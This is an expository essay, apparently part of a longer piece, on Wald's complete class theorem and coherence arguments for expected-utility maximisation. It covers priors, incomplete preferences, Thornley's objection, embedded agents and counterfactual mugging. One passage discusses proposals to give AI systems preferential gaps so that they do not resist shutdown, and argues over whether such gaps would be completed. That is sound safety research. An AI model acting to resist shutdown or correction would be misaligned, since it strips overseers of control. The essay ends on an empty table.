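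Carlsmith adds that the rate may change as the trader acquires more of one fruit, and that nobody can exploit this change. He also notes that consistent rates at the margin don't by themselves give a well-behaved utility function over everything. The two jobs illustrate the first requirement in its simplest form, because both choices concern the same two states and neither changes the terms of the other.

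New information between the choices loosens the requirement. Suppose the machine may make a noise after the first job, and treat each combination of condition and signal as its own state. Running the machine first and then repairing it only if she hears a noise is admissible, because some prior gives a fault a probability of 0.15 at the start and 0.6 after a noise. Running it first and then repairing it whether or not she hears a noise is still dominated. Her initial probability of a fault must be the average of her later ones, weighted by the probability of each signal, so if it was at most 0.2, it cannot be 0.5 or more both after a noise and after silence.

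Even this constraint disappears if the states are all the computable environments. In one of them, a customer pays a large bonus to anyone who runs the machine on the first job and repairs it on the second. The operator's two choices are inconsistent only if she is sure that no such customer exists, or at least that the loss from each job does not depend on what she does in the other. So how much the theorem rules out depends on how much the agent and its critic already agree about what each action would lead to.

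### Finding the rules that nothing dominates, and finding a good one

Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, accepts the theorem but doubts that it is useful. He would still have to find the Bayesian rule that improves on his own, and even that rule might not perform well. He argues that the theorem shows only that every "local optimum" is Bayesian, and he would rather have a rule that is close to the best one but not a local optimum than a local optimum that is far from the best.

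The quick patch in the machine example shows why this preference is reasonable. A mixture of two other rules narrowly dominates the patch. Someone who rejects the patch as inadmissible but accepts always running because it is admissible saves 1.3 if the machine is sound and loses 7 if it is faulty.

Steinhardt needs a standard for "close to the best one" that compares rules across states, because the best rule in a given state is usually one that assumes that state. If the machine is sound, for example, the best rule is to always run it. He suggests minimax as the standard. The minimax rule is often also a Bayes rule for some prior, but he does not mind this, because he wanted advice on how to arrive at a rule, and "choose some prior" left him with nearly all of that work.

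Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Steinhardt's essay that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox of algorithms, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. To change his mind, he said, someone would have to refute four results and also produce an alternative that survives the same scrutiny. The four were Wald's theorem, Cox's theorem, the Dutch book argument (that incoherent betting odds lead to certain loss) and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on preferences.

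He was more tentative about Wald's theorem. He said he understood it least of the set and that his view probably did not depend on it much. But he thought that if every local optimum is Bayesian, then non-Bayesian rules produce answers that are intrinsically wrong. He could imagine a good objection, that the Bayesian rule might win only unfairly, as the advice to buy the winning lottery ticket beats every other financial plan even though an agent has no way to arrive at it. He did not think Steinhardt had made this objection, since the theorem compares rules that go from observations to actions, and Steinhardt had not shown him a realistic frequentist algorithm that a Bayesian rule beats unfairly.

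Steinhardt answered that many local optima are horrible, and that identifying all of them isn't impressive in a theory of knowledge. Minimax picks out particular optima with useful guarantees, and it gives a complete rule for acting.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt were mostly answering different questions. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a method can be right if it produces dominated choices, and Steinhardt wanted to know how to choose a method. Another rule dominates the pair of minimax estimates for a coin tossed 100 or 10,000 times, which supports Yudkowsky, but the improvement is so small that someone who used the minimax estimates would lose little. Dominance shows that there is an error here but not that it is a large one, and it doesn't rule out the choice of an operator who always runs a machine that she thinks is probably faulty.

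### Priors fitted to behaviour

Neuroscientists have used the theorem in the opposite direction, starting with what a person does and looking for a prior and a loss that would make it optimal. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) set out a method for this in *Observing the Observer (I)*. Their perceptual model describes how a subject forms beliefs from her prior and what she senses. Their response model describes how those beliefs and her losses lead to the choices or reaction times that the experimenter records. The experimenter then infers the prior and the losses from these records.

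Daunizeau and colleagues cite the complete class theorem to show that this problem always has a solution, and add that the solution is never unique. They state the theorem first for "any admissible decision rule" and then for any rule, which they say is optimal for at least one pairing of model and loss. The second version is also true, but it does not depend on Wald's theorem. If one may choose the loss as well as the prior, one can set the loss to 0 when the subject does what she in fact does and to 1 otherwise. Every rule is then optimal, including repair on quiet. Wald's theorem excludes rules only because it fixes the loss first.

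Because a solution always exists, finding one cannot be evidence that the brain is Bayesian. Daunizeau and colleagues assume, rather than claim to show, that subjects make optimal decisions given their beliefs and losses, and they use that assumption to infer both. In 2015, Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues applied the idea to addiction, which they described as optimal inference with a suboptimal model of the world. This description may help a clinician if it identifies which belief is abnormal, but "optimal" in this sense is compatible with any behaviour. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis had criticised Bayesian "just-so stories" in psychology and neuroscience in 2012, meaning explanations that fit any data.

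Daunizeau and colleagues deal with the surplus of solutions by placing their own priors on the unknown quantities, which an experimenter can do when she knows something about the task. They also compare pairs of models by how probable each pair makes the data, which penalizes models flexible enough to fit anything. Both steps help to choose among Bayesian descriptions, but they don't test whether a Bayesian description is appropriate unless the comparison includes non-Bayesian models.

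A stronger test is to fit the prior in one task and see whether it predicts what the subject does in another. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed tests of this kind, which they called Bayesian transfer, in 2009. In the machine example, an operator who repairs after a noise and runs the machine after quiet, when a repair has a loss of 2, could have any prior from 1/17 to 1/2. If she runs the machine even after a noise when the loss from a repair is 5, her prior is at most 0.2. She should then also run it after quiet when the loss from a repair is 1, because repairing would need a prior of at least 4/13, or about 0.31. If she repairs it instead, no single prior fits all three tasks.

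Like the two jobs, this test excludes behaviour by requiring one exchange rate between the states across several choices. If the three tasks all concerned one machine and one signal, and each repair lasted for a single task, her plan as a whole would be dominated. When the tasks are separate, she may be using a different prior for each, and none of her choices is dominated on its own. The test cannot distinguish a prior from a loss that is larger in one state, but it can show whether their product stays the same from task to task. An operator who has only memorised what to do after each sound would have to learn again by trial and error when the losses change.

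### What a constraint on the prior adds

Nearly any behaviour fits some prior, so most of the content of "be Bayesian" has to come from limits on the prior. Dominance cannot justify limits that exclude more rules than dominance itself does. If a constraint excludes an admissible rule, any replacement has either the same risk in every state or a higher risk in some state. To recommend a replacement with a higher risk in some state, one must explain why that state matters less than the states where the replacement does better. This requires reasons for weighting the states, which dominance does not provide.

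One common constraint on the prior is *simplicity*. AIXI's prior can give each environment a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Steinhardt had already raised the problem of strange worlds in a passage of his comments that he labelled mostly rambling. For any program that might describe the world, he wrote, there is another, not much longer, that behaves identically until the present decision and then attaches a severe penalty to it. A Bayesian gives that program a low weight, but he thought this treats the question as solved when the reasons for the low weight still need examining.

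If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a million times smaller than the first's. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can hardly affect the average. A simplicity prior can therefore count against stabbing oneself with a pencil, which dominance could not do.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on which universal Turing machine runs it. This matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no such guarantee, since their dogmatic prior is itself a simplicity prior for a suitably chosen machine.

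Requiring that the rigged machine and an ordinary one be able to imitate each other with short programs would still allow some dogmatic priors. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, running the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one takes only seven extra bits. In the other direction, the extra length is roughly that of a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which is short if the policy is something like "do nothing". Leike and Hutter regard the rigged machines as unnatural, but they concede that comparing them with a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. They cite Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural machine by asking which ones others imitate most easily, but the distribution he sought does not exist.

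*Symmetry* is another constraint: states that the agent has no reason to distinguish should have equal probabilities. The resulting prior depends on which states one lists. Suppose the operator has ten mornings of signals ahead of her and gives equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of noise and quiet. After nine noisy mornings, her probability of a noise on the tenth is still one half, as it would be after any other nine mornings. If she instead treats every long-run frequency of noise as equally likely, which is also a symmetric prior, she learns from the nine noisy mornings and her probability of a noise on the tenth is 10/11.

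Dominance favours neither of them, and it doesn't favour symmetry either. Someone who always estimates a coin's probability of heads as 0.3 treats heads and tails differently for no reason, yet her rule is admissible. A minimax standard would favour symmetry here, because the symmetric rule of always estimating 0.5 has a worst-case squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for hers. But her estimate is better for every coin whose true probability of heads is below 0.4.

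*Calibration* requires the prior to match experience, so that events given a probability of 20%, for example, happen about 20% of the time. Suppose the operator gives each machine in a long series a 0.2 prior probability of being faulty, but the records show that only one in twenty is. She repairs on noise, and her loss averages 0.56 per machine, whereas always running the machines would average 0.5. Yet if the states are the possible long-run fault rates, her policy is admissible. It is the only optimal policy if the rate is 0.2, and a policy that learned the rate from the records would do slightly worse at that rate, because a run of sound machines would sometimes make its estimate too low.

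The standard of *regret* does exclude her policy. An agent's regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best member of some set of alternatives. Steinhardt gives the example of someone who bets on horses after watching a billion other people bet. One method lets this person soon do almost as well overall as the best of those bettors, however the races come out.

With logarithmic loss, he notes, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating. Ryabko's equal mixture of two forecasters loses at most one bit more than either. By the same argument, Bayesian updating that starts with equal weights on a billion bettors' forecasts loses at most about 30 bits more than the best bettor, or 0.01 bits a race over 3,000 races. The guarantee depends on giving some initial weight to the bettor who turns out to be best, so regret provides a reason for a spread-out prior that dominance does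 not. For other losses, the method that achieves the guarantee may not be Bayesian updating.

A bettor too small to affect a race can see afterwards how every other forecast would have done, but an agent whose actions change its situation usually sees only the results of what it did. Leike and Hutter consider standards that require an agent to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. The strongest is unattainable, but an agent that adds deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning can meet a weaker one, which concerns only average performance over time.

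They doubt that anyone should want this, though. The exploring agent has to try actions that it believes will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also compares the agent's prospects with the best still possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap with low rewards can meet it perfectly.

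## What the theorem assumes about preferences

Wald's theorem supplies the prior but takes the losses as given. A loss is a real number, so for any two outcomes in the same state, either one is worse or they are equally bad. The theorem also compares rules only by their average loss over the signals and any coins the agent tosses. An agent whose preferences don't fit these assumptions may choose a rule that counts as dominated without doing anything it would regret.

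### Averaging over the signal

If the operator's machine is faulty, repairing it when there is noise is a gamble between a loss of 2 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.2. The average loss is 3.6, the median is 2 and the worst case is 10.

Suppose a firm offers her a service contract with a loss of 0.4 if the machine is sound and 3 if it is faulty, whatever she hears. Its risk vector, (0.4, 3), dominates that of repairing on noise, (0.4, 3.6). But an operator who goes by the median loss in each state will still repair on noise. Her median loss is 0 if the machine is sound and 2 if it is faulty, and no other rule has a lower median in either state. Now raise the contract's loss on a faulty machine to 5. Repairing on noise dominates it, but an operator who goes by the worst signal in each state prefers the contract, because her worst losses are 0.4 and 5 rather than 2 and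 10. No prior makes either choice optimal. (The minimax rule is different. It looks at the worst state but averages over signals, so it is within the theorem.)

The theorem can still apply to an operator who dislikes risk, because she can rescale her losses if large ones are disproportionately bad for her. With cubed losses, the more expensive contract has a loss of 125 on a faulty machine and repairing on noise has an average loss of about 206, so an operator who minimises average loss could take the contract. No continuous rescaling can reproduce the preferences of the median operator, who would accept a one in five chance of any loss, however large, to save a penny. Averaging is easiest to defend for someone who looks after thousands of machines, because her total loss will be close to the sum of the averages, but someone making a single decision about one machine needs another reason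 to average.

### Thornley's objection

Most of the argument has been about completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If it does not, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. No loss function describes her preferences, because the album would need the same loss as the egg alone and also the same loss as the egg with a dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone.

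Writers on AI safety often list Wald's complete class theorem among the "coherence theorems", which they take to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. Thornley replies that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences in each set of circumstances, so it cannot show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

The theorem assumes complete preferences, but only within each state. The operator need not already be able to compare a rule that is better for sound machines with one that is better for faulty machines, because she can use the prior to compare them. The theorem therefore extends completeness across states, but only for an agent whose preferences are already complete within every state.

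Another argument for completeness does not use Wald's theorem. A person with a gap in her preferences might swap her egg for the album, then swap the album for a slightly damaged egg, which is worse than her original. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses examples like this to argue for complete preferences. He assumes that what it is rational to do at some point depends only on what one can still reach from there. Thornley's agent violates that assumption, because it remembers what it has turned down and refuses anything it likes less than one of those options. It never has to act against its preferences, and it never ends up with the damaged egg.

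Some readers of Thornley's post disliked the title. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions, and also thought completeness was a reasonable assumption. Thornley replied that people can use the term "coherence theorem" however they like, but there is no theorem that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in some situation.

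Other readers replied that decision theory is only about behaviour, and that an agent with such a memory behaves as if its preferences were complete. Thornley thinks we can't predict anything from behaviour until we say what the preferences are about. Someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting her money if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about sequences of trades. Once we settle what the options are, we can detect a gap in her preferences from her behaviour, by adding a dollar to one option and seeing whether her choice changes.

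### Is Savage's theorem a better foundation?

Another objection is that Wald's theorem assumes real-valued losses, and usually real-valued likelihoods as well, whereas Savage derives real-valued probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. Savage does need a condition that excludes infinitely large differences in value, but it is a condition on preferences, which a reader can consider and reject. It is harder to say which preferences someone accepts by writing down a real-valued loss.

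This seems a fair point against using Wald's theorem to derive probability from scratch. But it doesn't answer Thornley, because Savage assumes complete preferences over all acts, including acts that do well in different states, and Wald assumes less. Dominance also does not appear in Savage's theorem. The theorem describes what an agent's preferences must look like if they satisfy the axioms, and a further argument is needed to show what an agent loses by violating them.

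### Demski's attempt to assume less

Demski tries to reach Wald's conclusion while removing Wald's assumptions one at a time. *Complete Class* first makes likelihoods part of the state. It then replaces the numerical loss with a ranking in each state, and uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to turn each ranking into numbers. According to that theorem, an agent ranks lotteries with known chances by the average of some utility if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous (roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another) and satisfy *independence*. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.

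This step is sound because the theorem is proven, but it replaces the assumption that agents average losses with a set of axioms that an agent can violate. An agent who ranks options by their median loss violates independence. She prefers a loss of 3 to a loss of 10, but she is indifferent between a one in five chance of losing 3 and a one in five chance of losing 10 if she otherwise loses 2, because the median loss is 2 either way.

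The step also requires preferences over many lotteries. The 2022 blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* points out that if outcomes include everything the agent cares about, some lotteries make no sense. For example, if the operator cares about never gambling with a customer's safety, "a safe job, with no gamble taken" cannot be a prize in a gamble. To get around this, the post suggests testing decision rules on someone who cares only about money, and inferring that a rule that fails for her is not the right general rule.

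Demski next makes the coin flips used by randomised rules part of the state, so a faulty machine with a coin that lands heads and a faulty machine with a coin that lands tails are different states. If the operator prefers X to Y however the coin lands, a plan that gives her Y on heads and Z on tails is dominated by a plan that gives her X on heads and Z on tails. Independence then follows from admissibility. To do without continuity, Demski cites a theorem by Marcus Pivato and accepts that some utilities may be infinite. Demski calls these last steps a brief sketch of an argument still to be written in detail.

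The sketch leaves a gap, because admissibility alone does not lead to a prior if the state includes the results of coin tosses. Wald's theorem excludes Demski's option worth 2 in both states only because a coin toss between the other two options, each worth 10 in one state and 1 in the other, averages 5.5 in each state. If the coin's result is part of the state, the toss is worth 1 in half of the new states, so it no longer dominates the option worth 2. Deriving a prior then requires a further assumption, such as complete preferences between whole plans.

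Moving the signal into the state has a similar effect on the median operator. Her choice to repair after a noise, when the cheaper contract is available, is no longer dominated. It is optimal if, for example, the odds of a fault are 2 to 1 after a noise and 1 to 20 after quiet. Any prior that makes her choice optimal must put the first odds at least 28 times as high as the second, but the machine's actual frequencies put them 16 times as high. So under the theorem she now counts as a Bayesian with wrong beliefs about her machine.

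Completeness and transitivity within each state survive all of Demski's steps, so the derivation does not answer Thornley.

### Losses that the agent will not trade off

To see how much of the theorem still holds without completeness within a state, suppose the operator cares about money and injuries but refuses to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Each rule then has an expected loss of each kind in each state. With k states and m kinds of loss, dominance compares lists of k × m numbers instead of k.

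The separating hyperplane argument never used the fact that each entry belonged to a different state, so it applies to the longer list. If the operator can randomise, any undominated rule δ minimises a weighted sum of all the entries, with weights aⱼᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Let πⱼ be the total weight on state j, and let λᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ/πⱼ be the share of it that falls on loss i. (If πⱼ is zero, the shares do not matter.) The sum is then

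Σⱼ πⱼ Σᵢ λᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ, δ),

where Rᵢ is the risk for the i-th kind of loss. The πⱼ form a prior, and the λᵢⱼ combine the several losses into one. Every undominated rule is therefore a Bayes rule for some prior and some weighting of the losses.

The weighting of money against injury may differ between states. Suppose a test tells the operator whether a machine is sound before she decides whether to fit a guard. On a sound machine, the guard costs 1 unit of money and prevents 3 units of injury, and she does without it. On a faulty machine, it costs 3 and prevents 1, and she fits it. No other plan dominates hers, because any change would increase either the money spent or the injury in some state. But she counts a unit of injury as at most a third as important as a unit of money when the machine is sound, and at least three times as important when it is faulty. No single weighting fits both choices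 unless the prior gives one of the states zero probability.

If she already thought a fault had probability 1/2 and compared average losses, her plan would have an average loss of 1.5 of each kind. The opposite plan, with the guard only on the sound machine, would have an average loss of 0.5 of each and dominate hers. An agent that has a prior and applies dominance to average losses needs only one weighting of the kinds of loss for all states.

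Results that start from preferences rather than losses have a similar form. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. The remaining axioms yield a convex set of expected utilities that may depend on the state, at least one of which splits into a probability and a utility.

The operator's preferences are still incomplete, even though her rule has an as-if representation. Suppose she chooses between a repair that costs 4 with an injury risk of 1 and one that costs 1 with a risk of 4, and she picks the second. Her choice fits any weight on money of at least one half. Someone who actually gave money a weight of 0.6 would keep choosing the second repair until its cost had risen by 1, and would then switch. The operator may pick the first repair tomorrow even if the costs and risks haven't changed. The representation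 describes only her choice from one set of options, as do the priors that fit the choices of Kuzmics's Waldian.

Thornley claims that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. This is true of the agent's preferences, but in this setting every undominated policy can be represented that way. A commenter on his post guessed that something like this might hold, with a set of utility functions in place of one, but did not claim a proof. The argument above proves the part of that guess about choices when there are finitely many states and losses. It does not show that every preferential gap comes from a conflict between real-valued losses.

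Gaps in preferences also make it matter more whether chances are averaged. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album. The operator can take the left box, or the right box and a dollar. However the coin landed, she has no preference between the two outcomes. But both boxes give her the same chances of an egg or an album, and choosing the right one adds a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she should prefer the right box and the dollar. The multi-loss argument gives the same answer if she averages over the coin, and no answer if the coin's result is part of the state.

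### Sets of probabilities

Beliefs can have gaps too. Suppose the operator puts the probability of a fault between 0.1 and 0.6 and will not be more precise. Under *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in the 1970s, an option is acceptable if it is optimal for at least one probability in the set. Under *maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, an option is acceptable unless another has a lower expected loss for every probability in the set. For the operator, both standards allow repairing on noise and always repairing but exclude always running, which Wald's standard allows. If the set contained every prior, the E-admissible rules would be exactly the Bayes rules.

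Levi's and Walley's standards can give different results when the agent cannot randomise. For an agent with no opinion about the two states, the option worth 2 in both is maximal (Walley's standard), because neither of the others is better under every probability. But it is not E-admissible (Levi's standard), because no probability makes it best. Both standards exclude it once the coin toss is available. In general, the two standards give the same result if the agent can use all mixtures and its set of priors is convex and closed, and the proof is again a separation argument.

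An agent with a set of probabilities can still choose badly if it makes decisions one at a time. In the example of the two jobs, running the machine on the first and repairing it on the second was a dominated plan, yet each choice on its own is E-admissible for an operator whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.6. She avoids the dominated plan if she applies Levi's rule to whole plans.

### Do incomplete preferences get completed?

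Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that do not mind being shut down, so it matters whether the gaps would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that they would not. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like cheese least. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Each assigns his top three utilities of 3, 2 and 1. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either.

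For example, John and David start with a cheese pizza and get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. Before the offers arrive, they can sign a contract under which John stops vetoing trades from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing trades from anchovy to pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
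| No contract | 15% | 33% | 52% | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| John always gives way, David with probability 2/3 | 4% | 33% | 63% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Both always give way | 4% | 26% | 70% | 2.44 | 2.22 |

The contract in the second row keeps the chance of anchovy the same and shifts some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a random contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Preferences without that pattern can be represented by a utility function, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit to more complete ones.

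They say the argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that the two sides agree about which offers are likely, and that both sides look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. New information could also change a pizza's trading value.

The table partly supports them. The random contract is the best way to trade if John's utility has weight 1/3 and David's has 2/3, and the contract in the last row is best if the weights are equal. But neither contract dominates the other, and the pair's preferences do not determine which one to sign. Both contracts improve on the habit of refusing every trade that is not an immediate improvement. Thornley notes that an agent with this habit would refuse to swap its egg for the album even if it could then swap the album for an egg and a dollar. An agent that had the same gaps in its preferences but planned ahead would not have this habit.

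Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, works out how an agent with incomplete preferences could plan. He starts from a choice rule in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. Petersen's agent may follow any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless it earlier strictly preferred another plan that is also acceptable now. He proves that the agent never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty, and that it does not have to choose against its preferences to avoid one.

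Petersen also asks whether the agent's preferences would become complete in practice. He argues that they would not if the agent knows what choices are coming, because it could have followed any plan that was acceptable at the start. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it did not prefer hay. If unforeseen options turn up, some gaps in the agent's preferences can close. But Petersen proves that when the options fall into classes, with everything comparable inside a class and nothing comparable between classes, at least one option from each class stays open to the agent however many choices it faces. This result assumes that chance events play no part.

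Wentworth replied in the comments that Petersen's agent completes its preferences all at once, by picking a plan at the start and then behaving as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought that for the purpose of shutting an AI down, the agent's actual behavior matters, not which other plans it would have accepted. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if offered the same options again, whereas an agent with a strict preference would not.

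The multi-loss argument supports most of what Wentworth says about behaviour within a plan. If the agent's gaps come from several losses and it can randomise, any undominated plan it picks will fit some prior and some weighting of the losses. If it can't randomise, this can fail, because Petersen's agent may choose an option like the one worth 2 in both states, which no weighting supports. Petersen has shown that an agent can keep its gaps without choosing a dominated plan, so avoiding dominance gives it no reason to close them. Neither he nor Wentworth and Lorell have shown which kind of agent people are likely to build.

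## What the theorem assumes about states, options and computation

Completeness is a condition on an agent's preferences. Wald's theorem also assumes a description of the agent's situation: a list of states, a loss for each action in each state, and a set of decision rules that the agent can use without spending time or computation. In the machine example, the problem statement gave all of this. An agent in the world has to find its own description, which may not be a good one.

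### States that are missing from the list

Suppose some machines are *seized*. A seized machine makes a noise only 10% of the time and has the same losses as a faulty one. The operator has never heard of this condition and lists only two states.

| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Risk if seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair on noise | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
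| Repair on quiet | 1.6 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

If the operator's two states are the only ones possible, repairing the machine when it is noisy dominates repairing it when it is quiet. If we add a third state, in which the machine is seized, no rule or mixture of rules dominates repairing it when it is quiet, which is the Bayes rule for someone who thinks the machine has a 20% chance of being seized and is otherwise sound.

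Adding a state makes an admissible rule inadmissible only if another rule had exactly the same risk in every earlier state. Apart from such ties, adding states never shrinks the set of admissible rules and can enlarge it. When the states are all computable environments, as in Leike and Hutter, every policy is admissible. Someone has to choose which states to include, and dominance cannot settle that choice, because risks can be compared only once the states are specified.

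In statistics, whoever chooses the model decides which possibilities it covers. According to Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, a Bayesian method assumes that the data came from the prior, and is then guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method. The frequentist methods he prefers assume that at least one model in a given class is good, and guarantee an error not much above that model's. He thinks the Bayesian assumption rarely holds, though he grants that this need not trouble someone who regards the prior as an opinion. Since Bayesian methods often work anyway, he suspects that they depend on some other assumption that nobody has made explicit. The frequentist methods also need a list of models, but the list only has to include a good approximation.

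Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior, and it plans for the worst one in the set. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses an agent that sees a stream of bits, some of which it cannot predict. A Bayesian might be certain that these bits behave like tosses of a fair coin when only a third of them are ones. She would then give probability zero to that long-run frequency, so no amount of evidence would change her mind.

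Suppose someone offers her a bet on each of these bits that wins 1.2 if the bit is a one and loses 1 if it is a zero. She expects to gain 0.1 per bet, but she loses about 0.27 on average. An agent that allows for any frequency of ones from 1/3 to 2/3 refuses the bet, because its worst case is that same average loss. Wald's theorem applies to this agent too if the possible frequencies are the states. Refusing is optimal for anyone who thinks the chance of a one is below 5/11, so it is as Bayesian as accepting. The agent that refuses avoids the loss because its states include the true frequency.

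### An agent inside the world it models

*Complete Class* assumes an agent that knows how its actions play out in every possible world and is uncertain only about which world is actual. This is easiest to imagine for an agent outside the world it reasons about. A commenter on Scott Garrabrant's post *Bayesian probability is for things that are space like* describes a distinction that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, draw between two kinds of agent. A "cartesian" agent, such as AIXI, has a boundary between itself and its environment. A "naturalized" agent, such as any human or any AI that people build, is part of its environment. Such an agent cannot fully model the environment, and it is much less clear what it means for the agent to consider different actions.

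A complete description of a world includes the contents of the agent's own memory. An agent with 300 bits of memory therefore has at least 2³⁰⁰ possible worlds to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It cannot store a risk for each one, so it has to group worlds into coarse states such as "faulty".

When states are coarse, the risk vector depends on a prior over the worlds within each state, even though it was supposed to involve no opinion about the state. Suppose that half of all faulty machines have a loose belt, which always makes a noise, and half have a cracked shaft, which makes a noise 60% of the time. Together these give the 80% chance of noise that the operator uses for a faulty machine. The rule "repair on noise" then has a risk of 2 for a loose belt and 5.2 for a cracked shaft, which average to its risk of 3.6 for a faulty machine. In a workshop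 where every fault is a cracked shaft, the correct figure is 5.2.

The states must also leave out the agent's own choice and everything that depends on it. A complete description of the world would include what the agent does. But the theorem requires a loss for every pairing of state and action, and the loss from running a machine has no obvious meaning in a state where the operator repairs her machine.

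### When the agent's choice affects the state

Suppose the operator lists two states, "the machine breaks down tonight" and "it does not". Greasing the machine adds a loss of 1 and a breakdown adds a loss of 10. In either state she is better off by 1 if she does not grease it, so not greasing dominates, even if greasing would have prevented the breakdown. The mistake is to treat the breakdown as independent of what she does.

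She can repair the argument by defining each state by what would happen under each action. The machine might break down either way, only if she leaves it ungreased, only if she greases it, or not at all. In that order, not greasing has losses of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and greasing has losses of 11, 1, 11 and 1, so neither action dominates the other.

Garrabrant argues that beliefs raise the same problem. The usual case for Bayesian probability is that anyone who departs from it could predict better in every world, which assumes that the facts do not depend on one's beliefs about them. His example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." Suppose a forecaster must give a probability for it and her loss is the squared error. If she says 0.3, the sentence is true and she loses 0.49. If she says 0.7, it is false and she also loses 0.49. Her best answer is 0.5, with a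 loss of 0.25, even though the sentence is then certain to be false.

Garrabrant concludes that the argument for Bayesian probability covers only facts that do not depend on the agent in this way. One commenter replied that a Bayesian can always model the agent as part of the situation, and that most of the future, such as when the Sun will engulf the Earth, does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Both points are right, but the first changes the theorem's recommendation. If the state is the rule that connects her forecast to the truth, there is only one state, and her best forecast in it is 0.5, which is not her probability that the sentence is true, because she knows that it will be false.

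### Counterfactual mugging

In some problems the outcome depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation. The best-known example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, given here with the sides of the coin swapped. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns about the arrangement only when Omega asks for the money.

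The states are heads and tails, and the agent has two policies, paying if asked and refusing. In gains rather than losses, paying gives (−100, 10,000) and refusing gives (0, 0). Neither dominates, so both are admissible. If tails has probability q, paying is better in advance when 10,000q exceeds 100(1 − q), that is, when q is above 1/101 (about 0.0099). For a fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950.

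An agent that updates by Bayes' theorem and then chooses will refuse. Once Omega has asked for money, the agent is certain that the coin landed heads, and paying simply loses $100. For the operator, updating gave the same choices as minimising average risk in advance, because each observation had its own part of the average, which depended only on her action after it. Here the average gain of a policy δ is

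P(heads) · G(heads, δ(asked)) + P(tails) · G(tails, δ(asked)),

where G is the gain. The choice after being asked appears in both terms, so the sum does not split. The agent that updates maximises only the first term.

The other part of Wald's theorem still holds, provided that the results of a mixed policy are the average of the results of the policies it mixes. The hyperplane argument uses only the list of results for each policy, so it does not matter how those results come about. The condition is met if Omega gives $9,000 on average to an agent that pays 90% of the time. If Omega instead gives nothing to any agent that might refuse, the agent that pays 90% of the time has gains of (−90, 0), and refusing outright dominates its policy.

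So an undominated policy here is still best under some prior, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to update. It does not rule out refusing to pay either, since refusing is best for someone who was already sure of heads. Writers on the problem have also discussed a symmetric version, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. In that version, the theorem does rule out refusing.

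| Policy | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
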